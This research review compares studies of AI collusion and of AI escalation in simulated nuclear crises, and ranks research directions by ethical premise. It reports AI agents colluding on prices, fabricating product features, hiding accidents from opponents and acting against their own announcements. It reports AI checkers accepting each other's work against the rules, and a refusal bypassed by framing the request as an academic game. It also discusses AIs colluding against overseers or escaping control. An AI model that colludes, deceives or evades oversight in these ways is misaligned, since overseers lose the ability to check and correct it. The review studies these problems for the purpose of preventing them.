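High prices alone don't prove that agents would punish a rival for undercutting them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test this by copying a running market. In the copy, they force one agent to change its price for one round and compare the other agent's response with its behaviour in the original market. Q-learning agents answered a price cut with a cut about 1.3 times as large, so undercutting them lost money.

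Tran and Yu tested nine language models in the pricing game without special training or instructions to punish. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Other models often charged high prices because they followed fixed rules or stuck to numbers in their prompts, and many wrote about price wars but never started one.

Tran and Yu also trained small models against different rivals and then paired each model with a copy of itself. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, but ignored a partner that undercut them. Some models trained against a rival that cheated learned to match its price cuts. Both kinds of pair could earn the same cartel profits, but only the pairs trained against a cheating rival could enforce the high prices, and only in four of nine training runs.

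The difference matters for choosing a remedy. If the agents have no arrangement to betray, a reward for informers is useless, and a better prompt or model may be enough. But customers pay too much whether or not the agents have an arrangement, so someone concerned only with near-term harm should want to fix both problems.

### How fragile is collusion?

Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion survives when the sellers differ, as they usually would outside the laboratory. Their agents used an openly available version of DeepSeek-R1. They ran each arrangement ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run, and told the agents in the prompts how much to value future profits.

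| Sellers | Price above $1.47 |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that values only present profit | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning agent that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
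| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Two agents that valued only present profit charged almost exactly $1.47, as the theory predicts. Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size had little effect. The smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion, but their baseline exaggerates the effect. They use $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers are added. With the same demand formula and settings, it would be about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The agents' prices were about 46, 23 and 15 per cent above those levels. Adding sellers still helps, but five agents were far from fully competitive.

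Relying on firms choosing different AI models to prevent collusion would also be risky. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Their agents chose quantities instead of prices, which may partly explain this.

### Written rules and enforced rules

In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, two firms could each make two products. They could collude by dividing the market, so that each dominated one product.

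The researchers used six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs under each of three conditions. In the first, agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts prohibited it. In the third, a program monitored for signs of market division and imposed penalties. After a warning, it could take 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and then suspend the firm. Firms that stopped dividing the market could regain good standing.

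| Rules | Runs with at least strong collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the threat of a penalty was rarely enough to prevent it. The program warned or punished at least one agent in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

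The experiment measured collusion by how much firms concentrated on one product, the same behaviour the program punished. This is a weakness because agents might learn to avoid that pattern while still restricting output in other ways. Total profits were 16 per cent lower than in the runs without rules, but fines account for some of that difference, so it is hard to know how much customers would have gained.

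Garra's experiment repeats the GPT-4 study with DeepSeek-V3.1, measures prices directly, and adds three interventions. It reports prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With the prompt that encouraged higher prices, the index averaged 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered it to 0.24. Deducting damages from the agents' profits without telling them lowered it to 0.08. Adding a third seller that chose random prices near the old competitive level lowered it to −0.37, below the competitive price for the three-seller market.

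Garra made the damages grow with the accumulated overcharge, based on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which such damages lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, while fixed fines have no effect on it. Each of Garra's averages comes from only seven runs of one model, so they are weak evidence of how large each effect is. The warning had more effect here than the prohibition in the Cournot experiment, but in both experiments changing what agents earned worked better than telling them how to behave.

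Penalties can also hurt firms that have done nothing wrong. Tran and Yu calculate that a firm with no cartel partner, maximising only its current profit, would match 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's price cut. A monitor that punished firms whenever their prices moved together would therefore punish ordinary competition.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in an online market where AI sellers invent product features. The platform sees only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. The paper's penalty applies only when complaints exceed the usual rate of mistaken ones, and it grows with the excess. A collusion monitor could likewise allow for how much competitors' prices normally move together. Instructions alone did poorly in this setting too. Sellers under competitive pressure had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 per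 cent even when their prompts told them to be honest.

### Deposits and informers

A platform can also make agents pay a deposit before they join. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the first colluder to report the others with good evidence receives their deposits. If a cartel has n members, the reward is n − 1 deposits, so larger cartels are easier to break. Informers must report before the collusion does damage, so they cannot collect the cartel's profits first and the reward afterwards. They also put up a second deposit, which they lose if the report proves false.

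A cartel might respond by demanding deposits of its own and keeping the deposit of anyone who informs. Liu and colleagues therefore use cryptography to hide the informer's identity, even from the person who runs the system.

In the simulation, ten agents shared 1,000 tasks that paid 100 each. Between two and five agents could collude, either by keeping tasks for themselves or by physically blocking others. Without a deposit, the collusion rate was 100 per cent for every model. With the models' randomness turned off, a deposit of 1,000 ended collusion among agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro, while DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 2,000.

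Removing other parts of the scheme made it less effective. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63 to 85 per cent. Without the reward, GPT-5.4's rate at a deposit of 500 rose from 53 to 67 per cent, and DeepSeek's rate began to rise again at very high deposits, reaching 53 per cent at 4,000.

These deposits are far below what the theory requires for a guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove that at least one member will inform if the deposit is at least half the profit from all the tasks together. If the tasks cost almost nothing to do, that minimum would be about 50,000. Much smaller deposits worked, which is encouraging, but the proof doesn't explain why these models stopped colluding, and other models might not stop.

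The scheme also depends on an honest manager who can tell whether a report is true. Liu and colleagues suggest watching whether the accused agents later behave as the informer predicted. This check is easier to apply to robots blocking a doorway than to sellers whose prices could match without collusion.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

If agents collude only because they gain from it, they should stop when they no longer gain. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Sticky Collusion* with pairs of AI agents. Each agent checked a piece of code for bugs, and its partner then accepted or rejected the result. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log, but the logs never fitted into the short messages the agents could exchange, so rejecting was the only way to follow the rules. Verdicts that matched the quality of the work earned a higher reward, so accepting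 usually earned more than rejecting.

Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. Once a pair had colluded twice, he saved its history and restarted it under different conditions. He used 15 histories for each of three models and did 1,325 runs in all.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
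| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points for each acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent did not reliably end collusion. If the reward had stopped, the newcomer always rejected its partner's work, but the remaining agent still accepted 73, 99 and 56 per cent of the newcomer's work, in the order of the table. If the reward continued, collusion often returned. With GPT-6-Luna, it formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, whether one or both agents were new. When the newcomer came from a different developer, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

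Deleting part of the agents' memory usually failed to end collusion, but fixing the original problem worked. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit, then planted faulty work, which the former colluders wrongly accepted in only 2 of 135 cases.

This last result makes the behaviour less alarming, because the agents were working around a rule that made their job impossible, and they stopped when they could check the work properly. Still, the experiment shows that the incentive condition for a cartel can fail to predict what language models do. An agent may keep colluding because its own record makes collusion look normal, so anyone who removes a bad incentive should also check that the behaviour has stopped.

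### The harm to customers

Near-term concerns are enough to justify this work, because firms already let software set prices. Keppo and colleagues mention that Delta Air Lines is using generative AI to set some domestic fares. They also cite the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The case concerns the sharing of information that could help competitors coordinate. They also discuss earlier field research, which found that algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted it.

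Under the demand formula from the pricing experiments, every 100 potential customers lose about $29 in value when the price rises from the competitive $1.47 to the $1.80 that the two patient agents charged. The sellers gain about $21 of this. The remaining $8 is lost altogether, because some people who would have bought the product at the lower price no longer do. Someone who cares only about total wealth would count just that $8 as harm, a little over a quarter of the customers' loss. That person and the customers both have a reason to object, whatever their views about extreme suffering or the distant future.

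A $5 million research programme that prevented a 1 per cent overcharge on $500 million of sales would save customers as much as it cost. That saving is much easier to check than a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in the risk of catastrophe. But economists and competition authorities already work on collusion, so an additional AI conflict researcher may achieve less than the size of the harm suggests.

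### AIs that cooperate against their overseers

People focused on extinction risk have a different reason to worry about collusion. People can't check everything AI systems produce, so developers may have some systems check others. If the systems are misaligned, they might cooperate against their human overseers, and a safeguard that relied on their independence would fail.

Fines and deposits would be much weaker protection against AIs escaping human control than against collusion in a market. A pricing agent can gain only so much from a cartel, but escaped AIs might gain more than any fine could take away, and nobody would be left to collect the fine. The scheme works only if Liu and colleagues' honest manager remains in charge. A market monitor can also watch hundreds of rounds before it acts, while an attempt to escape control might happen only once.

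Rewards for informers may do better, but their effect depends on how much the AIs trust each other. Suppose two AIs each value a successful joint attempt at 1,000. The attempt works half the time if neither reports it and never works if either does, and people will give a reward worth 60 to any AI that reports it. An AI that fully trusts its partner expects 500 from taking part, so it stays silent. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its partner will report, taking part is worth only 50, so it prefers the reward. A modest reward can therefore work if the AIs already distrust each other and believe that people will deliver it.

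The experimental methods may carry over better than the results. Researchers can copy an AI agent and rewind its history, which they can't do with a company executive. They could adapt Tran and Yu's forced deviations and Cahyono's saved histories to test whether an AI checker would cover for a partner that breaks a safety rule. Cahyono's agents are closer to this situation than pricing agents are, but wiping their memory stopped the collusion because it depended on their shared history. Misaligned goals learned in training would survive the wipe.

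Someone who wants to prevent extinction should therefore prioritize funding experiments on AI systems that check each other over funding more pricing games. Upside-focused people have reason to support the same experiments. They may also worry that a lasting arrangement among AI systems could keep most resources for a few owners, even if everyone survives.

### Why a suffering-focused person may rank this work low

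If two misaligned AIs take over and divide the world between them, they are not fighting each other. Someone whose main fear is that powerful AIs will carry out threats may consider this less bad than a takeover by AIs that are at war with each other, and breaking up the arrangement could start such a war.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project against collusion lowers the risk of extinction by 5 in a million but raises the risk of astronomical suffering by 0.5 in a million, because some AIs that would have colluded fight instead. If astronomical suffering counts ten times as much as extinction, the benefit and the harm cancel out. If the two count equally, the net benefit is equivalent to lowering extinction risk by 4.5 in a million, so dropping the suffering-focused premise makes the project more attractive.

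The argument depends on what the AIs would do with their shared power. They might create suffering for reasons of their own, or join forces to threaten others. A suffering-focused person who expected this would want to stop them. The argument also applies only to AIs that could fight a catastrophic war. A suffering-focused person has no reason to defend a cartel of pricing agents, but would probably rather spend money on something other than preventing one.

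## Do near-term and survival concerns justify research on AI and escalation?

AI systems on opposite sides of a military crisis may not cooperate enough to keep it from escalating, although AI agents that cooperate too readily can also do harm by cheating customers or overseers. People have reason to fear nuclear war whether or not they hold a suffering-focused view. It is less clear how much experiments with AI models reveal about real crises, and whether preventing such wars would much improve humanity's chances of survival in addition to saving lives.

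### How AI could make a crisis worse

Armed forces already use AI to act faster. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used a system called Maven to give commanders targeting information in minutes that once took hours or days (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). AI may soon play a larger part in nuclear forces too. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the United States is modernising its nuclear command systems, and that early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track possible missile launches.

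Acting faster can mean skipping the checks that catch a false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a real missile attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm one day in a thousand. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is only about 1 per cent. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also raises the alarm, the chance rises to about 91 per cent; if it doesn't, the first alarm is almost certainly false. A state that feels it must respond before the second system reports is therefore responding to an alarm that has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

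AI systems may also misread signals. One state might move troops to show resolve, and its rival's AI might classify this as preparation for an attack. The rival then moves its own troops, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. Accidents are similarly dangerous because the side that made the mistake knows it was one, but the other side sees only the result. An AI adviser that treats every concession as a defeat may never suggest the concession that would end the crisis.

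*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could also make nuclear threats more effective, which would strengthen the incentive to commit first. But better information could calm a crisis. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks.

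### Three models in simulated nuclear crises

Worries about automated war games predate today's models. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2021 finding that heavily automated games were more likely to lead to nuclear use. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which a single language model controlled all eight countries, choosing from 27 kinds of action over two weeks. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) recounts that all five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly and as far as nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback escalated most.

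In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave newer models a longer and more complicated crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both leaders assess the situation and predict the other's next move. Then, at the same time, each announces an intention and chooses an action, which need not match. The actions form a 30-step ladder from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres. At the nuclear levels, which begin with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, each action has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moves it up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knows that the escalation was unintended.

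At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. There were three all-out nuclear attacks. Gemini chose one, and the other two happened when accidents turned GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into attacks on cities.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about them, but no model told its opponent, and opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne set the accident rates, so the games can't show how common such accidents would be, but they do show how dangerous it is to stay at the nuclear levels for long. With a 10 per cent accident risk per action, ten nuclear-level actions have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one accident.

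The models' announcements also didn't reliably predict their actions. Claude usually did what it had announced at low levels of escalation, but it went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its more serious actions. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models. In games with a deadline it won six of eight, and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Payne didn't vary deadlines separately from the rest of the scenario, so other differences between the crises may explain part of the change.

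No model made a concession in about 650 decisions, although the ladder has eight options below a return to the starting position, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Payne finds this somewhat alarming, but the design of the games explains at least part of it. Whichever side escalates further in a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game, so a side that launches an all-out attack alone can win. The models never saw the numbers behind the ladder, but they saw how each turn affected the territory. One scenario also included a warning that backing down "will be interpreted as strategic weakness".

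Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than they made opponents yield. Opponents stepped down after only 27 per cent of 285 explicit conditional threats. But the other 73 per cent include cases where the opponent carried on as before, and Payne doesn't report how often opponents stepped down without being threatened. The figures show that threats usually failed, but not that they made matters worse.

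The evidence that credibility speeds up conflict is weaker still, because it comes mainly from a single game. In that game, two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible and used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and they went 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which distrusted each other, reached the nuclear levels on the first turn.

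### How much depends on the question

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on many short questions instead of a few long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences such as a warning that the state's survival was in danger. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

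In the escalation scenarios, a model recommends no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a threat or use of nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

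This benchmark, Payne's games and Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) all tested GPT-5.2. In the experiment, Touchent asked models to advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. Touchent told the models in the instructions that the country's leaders expected to win, and didn't mention civilians or ethics there.

| Test | GPT-5.2's choice of nuclear use |
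|---|---|
| Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne's games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne's games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent's defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon during a game but only one in a single answer. Still, the same model went from almost never choosing nuclear use to almost always choosing it, so it makes little sense to ask how escalatory a model is without describing the situation.

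One explanation is that the goals in the game matter more than the model. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states in which the AI players set their own aims and could propose any move. The players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis escalated to nuclear strikes. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which feature of their game mattered.

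Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect the cause is the training data. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down, and governments' public statements exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Both explanations may be partly right. League and Dawson propose distinguishing between them with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, which would be among the cheapest useful experiments in the field.

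Even if the goals caused the escalation, that would not be very reassuring, because real governments also tell their advisers to settle disputes on favourable terms.

The models' answers are also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts in the benchmark, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official who asks once could be advised to make a nuclear threat, while a colleague who asks the same question is advised to show restraint. Consistent answers aren't necessarily safer, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

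The fixed answer options may also distort the results. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added, and models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed had a nuclear element. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more aggressive than the officials they might advise.

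### Advice to people who make the decision

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If they keep that pledge, a model's recommendation can affect those decisions only by influencing the people who read it.

Kahn and colleagues measured such an effect by asking 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, and 702 young members of the public in nine countries, to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The cadets changed theirs about 60 per cent as often as the public.

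Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the description was unrelated to the advice's accuracy. A careless safety test could therefore do harm by leading officers to trust bad advice.

Distrust of automated systems can be just as dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew rejected its combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot the plane down.

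Identifying aircraft is very different from deciding whether to start a war, and Jensen and colleagues leave it to future research whether models' tendencies change people's decisions. A direct test would put experienced officials in the same crisis and randomly assign each a restrained or an aggressive AI adviser. If decisions hardly differed between the two groups, the alarming results from games between models would matter much less for the near term.

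### What might prevent escalation

The most developed remedy is evaluation before deployment. The experiments show that a good evaluation would need to include deadlines and more than one language. GPT-5.2 would have looked fairly safe if Payne had tested it only without deadlines. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, changing the order of the options and varying the country. They also want evaluators to test the complete system that an agency will use, because its instructions and documents may change the answers. These methods can reveal problems, but none of the studies shows that evaluation has made a deployed system safer.

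Governments can also limit what AI may do, as in the pledges of human control, but rivals can't easily check those pledges. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under a Cold War treaty used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system won't escalate. The paper also discusses more modest steps that don't require agreed limits, such as openness about military AI research.

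Training models to refuse questions about nuclear strikes would offer little protection against a determined user. Several of the nine models Touchent tested refused when asked directly, but all nine answered once Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

Another remedy is to slow decisions down. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards with AI in mind. Such reviews could identify where automation has removed time to think. Payne's deadline games suggest that time pressure is dangerous, but a deadline is different from having little time to deliberate, and none of these experiments tested a mandatory delay.

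Making a model deliberate has mixed effects, and what it thinks about seems to matter more than whether it deliberates. Elbaum and Panter repeated a version of Rivera's game with a small open model and asked it to write down ways to de-escalate before acting. Its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions fell from about six across ten simulations to none. But when Touchent told Claude Sonnet to write out all its reasoning in English, its launch rate in the winning scenario rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the same English prompt was used but Sonnet was told to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent.

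Elbaum and Panter gave all eight countries the same instruction and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A government might remove such an instruction if it believed its rival had none. GPT-5.2's losses in Payne's open-ended games show why, but they count as losses only under rules that rewarded escalation.

Better communication between rivals could help too. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two AI agents choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. Each agent did best by attacking alone, but both did better under peace than if they attacked each other. When the agents could send each other non-binding messages, war broke out in 42.5 per cent of 80 games, compared with 65 per cent of 80 games without messages.

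Almost all of these wars began in the first period, before either agent could have read a message from the other. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from knowing that a channel existed, or from having to write a public message alongside the decision. This is mildly encouraging for crisis hotlines, but it doesn't show that AI systems can resolve a crisis by exchanging messages once it has begun.

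A hotline is also of little use if nobody admits a mistake. Researchers could repeat Payne's games with a system that automatically reports accidents to the opponent. They would also need to test false reports, since a state could attack on purpose and then call it an accident. Reports would be much more valuable if the opponent could verify them instead of relying on a promise to be honest.

### How much does this help humanity survive?

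Near-term concerns are enough to justify much of this work. Armed forces are already using AI, a nuclear war could kill billions of people, and many of the useful experiments are inexpensive. But staff at think tanks, universities and US national laboratories have already written several of the studies above, so an extra researcher may add more by testing how officials use AI advice, or how to report accidents, than by running another game to see whether models escalate.

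The extinction-focused case depends on how likely a nuclear war is to kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Such a war could cause a worldwide famine if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests. But the famine would cause extinction only if it reached every place where people could still find or store food. On Ord's estimates, only about one full-scale nuclear war in fifty would permanently destroy humanity's potential. Although these estimates are one philosopher's judgements, the gap between mass death and extinction is large enough to change priorities.

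Suppose one project reduces the chance of a nuclear war that kills two billion people, and another reduces the chance of extinction through misaligned AI. The reductions in the first row of this table are invented.

| | Nuclear project | Alignment project |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of the disaster | 10 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected lives saved among people alive today | 20,000 | About 8,000 |
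| Reduction in extinction risk | 0.2 in a million | 1 in a million |

The nuclear project is two and a half times as good as the alignment project on near-term grounds, but the alignment project is five times as good on extinction-focused grounds. Someone who only wants humanity to survive therefore has reason to support work on nuclear escalation, but should expect alignment work to do more good unless the nuclear work is far more tractable.

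Upside-focused people may rank it higher, because a war that people survive could still make the future worse. Suppose each survivable war makes the future a tenth less valuable on average. Out of fifty wars, the one that ends humanity's prospects destroys the value of one whole future, and the other 49 together destroy almost five times as much. The nuclear project would then rank slightly above the alignment project. But if survivors eventually rebuilt a civilisation as good as the one they lost, the upside-focused case would be no stronger than the extinction-focused one.

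Escalation can also threaten survival without a nuclear war. A state that is losing a fast cyber conflict may remove human approval from its AI systems to keep up, and its rival may then do the same. If those systems are misaligned, people could permanently lose control even if the original conflict did little damage. People focused on preventing extinction should therefore give this possibility more attention than the conflict's death toll would suggest.

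### Conflicts between AI systems themselves

Panda and Reddie object that games between language models provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. This is a good reason not to treat Payne's results as forecasts of human wars. But if AI systems one day make decisions in a crisis themselves, researchers will need to understand their behaviour, and games without human players will become more relevant.

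Adding AI systems can make war more likely even if no individual system becomes more aggressive, because there are more systems that could start one. When Chupilkin added a third agent, the share of games that ended in war rose from 65 to 81 per cent. Much of this increase may come simply from having another agent that could attack. If two agents each independently attack in 41 per cent of games, war breaks out in 65 per cent of them, and a third such agent raises this to 79 per cent.

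Some of the remedies would also apply to autonomous systems. These systems could use verified accident reports and shared communication channels, perhaps more easily than governments can, because they could exchange detailed records of what went wrong. Evaluators could test them under deadlines and with different goals. Human review is harder to apply because two systems might exchange thousands of moves before anyone had read the first. Agreed pauses would have to be built into the systems, and each side would need to verify that the other's system had stopped.

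Instructing AI systems to seek de-escalation would offer little protection if the systems were misaligned and ignored the instructions. Work on misaligned systems could still help humanity survive while people can intervene, or if the fighting itself would kill people.

Suffering-focused people may have less reason than others to fund work on AI advice to governments, because a nuclear war, though terrible, would probably not cause suffering on an astronomical scale. They have more reason to care about escalation between powerful AI systems that could spread beyond Earth and carry out threats there.

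## How would money and effort shift without the suffering-focused premise?

A funder who stopped giving suffering special priority would still find worthwhile projects in all five directions. But surrogate goals would become a lower priority, and measures against collusion would move from the bottom of the list to near the top. The ratings in this table reflect the strength of the case for each direction, before accounting for work that others would fund anyway.

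| Direction | Near-term grounds | Extinction-focused grounds | Upside-focused grounds | Suffering-focused grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate goals and other SPIs | Weak: nobody knows how much harm commercial threats do | Moderate: they could make wars between human-run states less deadly | Moderate to strong: they reduce waste, and suffering keeps its ordinary weight | Strong: executed threats would hit something harmless |
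| Preventing commitment races | Weak: owners can usually renegotiate | Strong: rival states could bind their AIs to a catastrophic clash | Strong: early AIs could lock in a bad policy for their successors | Strong: misaligned AIs and distant rivals matter too |
| Threat-resistant bargaining, including less spiteful AIs | Moderate: an agent has already tried to pressure someone | Moderate: firmness helps against demands for total control, but can be reckless against small ones | Moderate to strong: extortion drains resources from people with good values | Strong for reducing spite, mixed for refusing threats |
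| Measures against collusion | Strong: customers already overpay | Strong for AIs that check each other, weak for pricing agents | Strong for AIs that check each other, moderate for lasting cartels | Weak or negative: AIs that stop colluding may fight |
| Escalation management | Strong: a nuclear war could kill billions | Moderate: few such wars would end humanity's prospects | Moderate: survivors might build a worse civilisation | Weak for human wars, strong for wars between powerful AIs |

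These ratings are judgements. Nobody has measured the probabilities behind them, and a good experiment could move several of them.

### Counting the work that would happen anyway

A grant does good only if it pays for something that would otherwise not have happened. Suppose an upside-focused donor is choosing among three projects that cost the same, with these invented figures:

| | Collusion among pricing agents | Collusion among AIs that check each other | Keeping SPIs available |
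|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit if nobody else did the work | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Chance that someone else would do it | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Share that alignment would achieve anyway | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Benefit the donor adds | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The SPI project overtakes the pricing project even though its benefit would be less than half as large if nobody else did either.

Competition authorities already have reason to pay for work on pricing agents. Alignment won't help much there, because an agent aligned with its owner may collude when collusion raises the owner's profits. Developers have their own reasons to stop assistants from blackmailing customers, and governments have reasons to avoid nuclear war. Alignment should help more with AIs that cover for each other, but developers can't rely on it for that, because they use AI checkers partly in case alignment has failed.

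Research on SPIs and commitment races has fewer likely funders. Two perfectly loyal AIs can still commit to incompatible demands, and a company earns little by preventing a conflict that may never happen. But other funders may have considered the work and decided it wouldn't succeed, so its neglect doesn't prove that it's valuable.

With these adjustments, a plausible order of priority is:

| | Near-term | Extinction-focused | Upside-focused | Suffering-focused |
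|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escalation | Collusion | Commitment races | Surrogate goals and SPIs |
| 2 | Collusion | Commitment races | Surrogate goals and SPIs | Threat resistance |
| 3 | Threat resistance | Escalation | Collusion | Commitment races |
| 4 | Commitment races | Threat resistance | Threat resistance | Escalation |
| 5 | Surrogate goals and SPIs | Surrogate goals and SPIs | Escalation | Collusion |

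Directions ranked next to each other in any column could easily swap places. Escalation ranks last on upside-focused grounds mainly because governments and think tanks already work on it, and it would rise if survivable wars tend to do lasting damage. The largest changes in rank between columns are more reliable. Surrogate goals fall from first to last on both near-term and extinction-focused grounds, while collusion rises from last to second on near-term grounds and to first on extinction-focused grounds.

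### The work that loses most

Protection against threats to altruistic values loses the most money and effort. In the earlier example of a threatener with 1 per cent of all resources, giving suffering ten times the weight of happiness made the worst threat about nine times as bad. A donor who drops the premise therefore needs such protection to be about nine times as tractable as before to justify the same spending.

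Safeguards that help only after humanity has lost would also become a much lower priority. Examples include a surrogate goal for an AI that has outlived everyone and caution about distant rivals in an AI that has taken over Earth. But these safeguards keep some value. In Forethought's list of project ideas, Finnveden suggests making a misaligned AI care just enough about people to leave them a small utopia. The AI would give up very little by doing so, since the solar system is a negligible fraction of the resources it could reach.

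If an AI takes over in the next few years, this small utopia would save billions of people alive now, so the near-term case for it is very strong. The extinction-focused case is much weaker because people would still have lost control of their future for good. An upside-focused person would gain very little because the AI would use nearly everything else for its own ends. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today may therefore have more reason to fund some of these backup plans than someone who cares about the distant future.

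Chi (2024), in *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, likewise suggests trying many simple interventions in the hope that one gives even an uncontrolled AI better values. But Chi's best guess, which has changed often, is that futures without human control are less important to influence than futures with it. If so, a donor without the suffering-focused premise should spend some money on backup plans but not make them the main programme.

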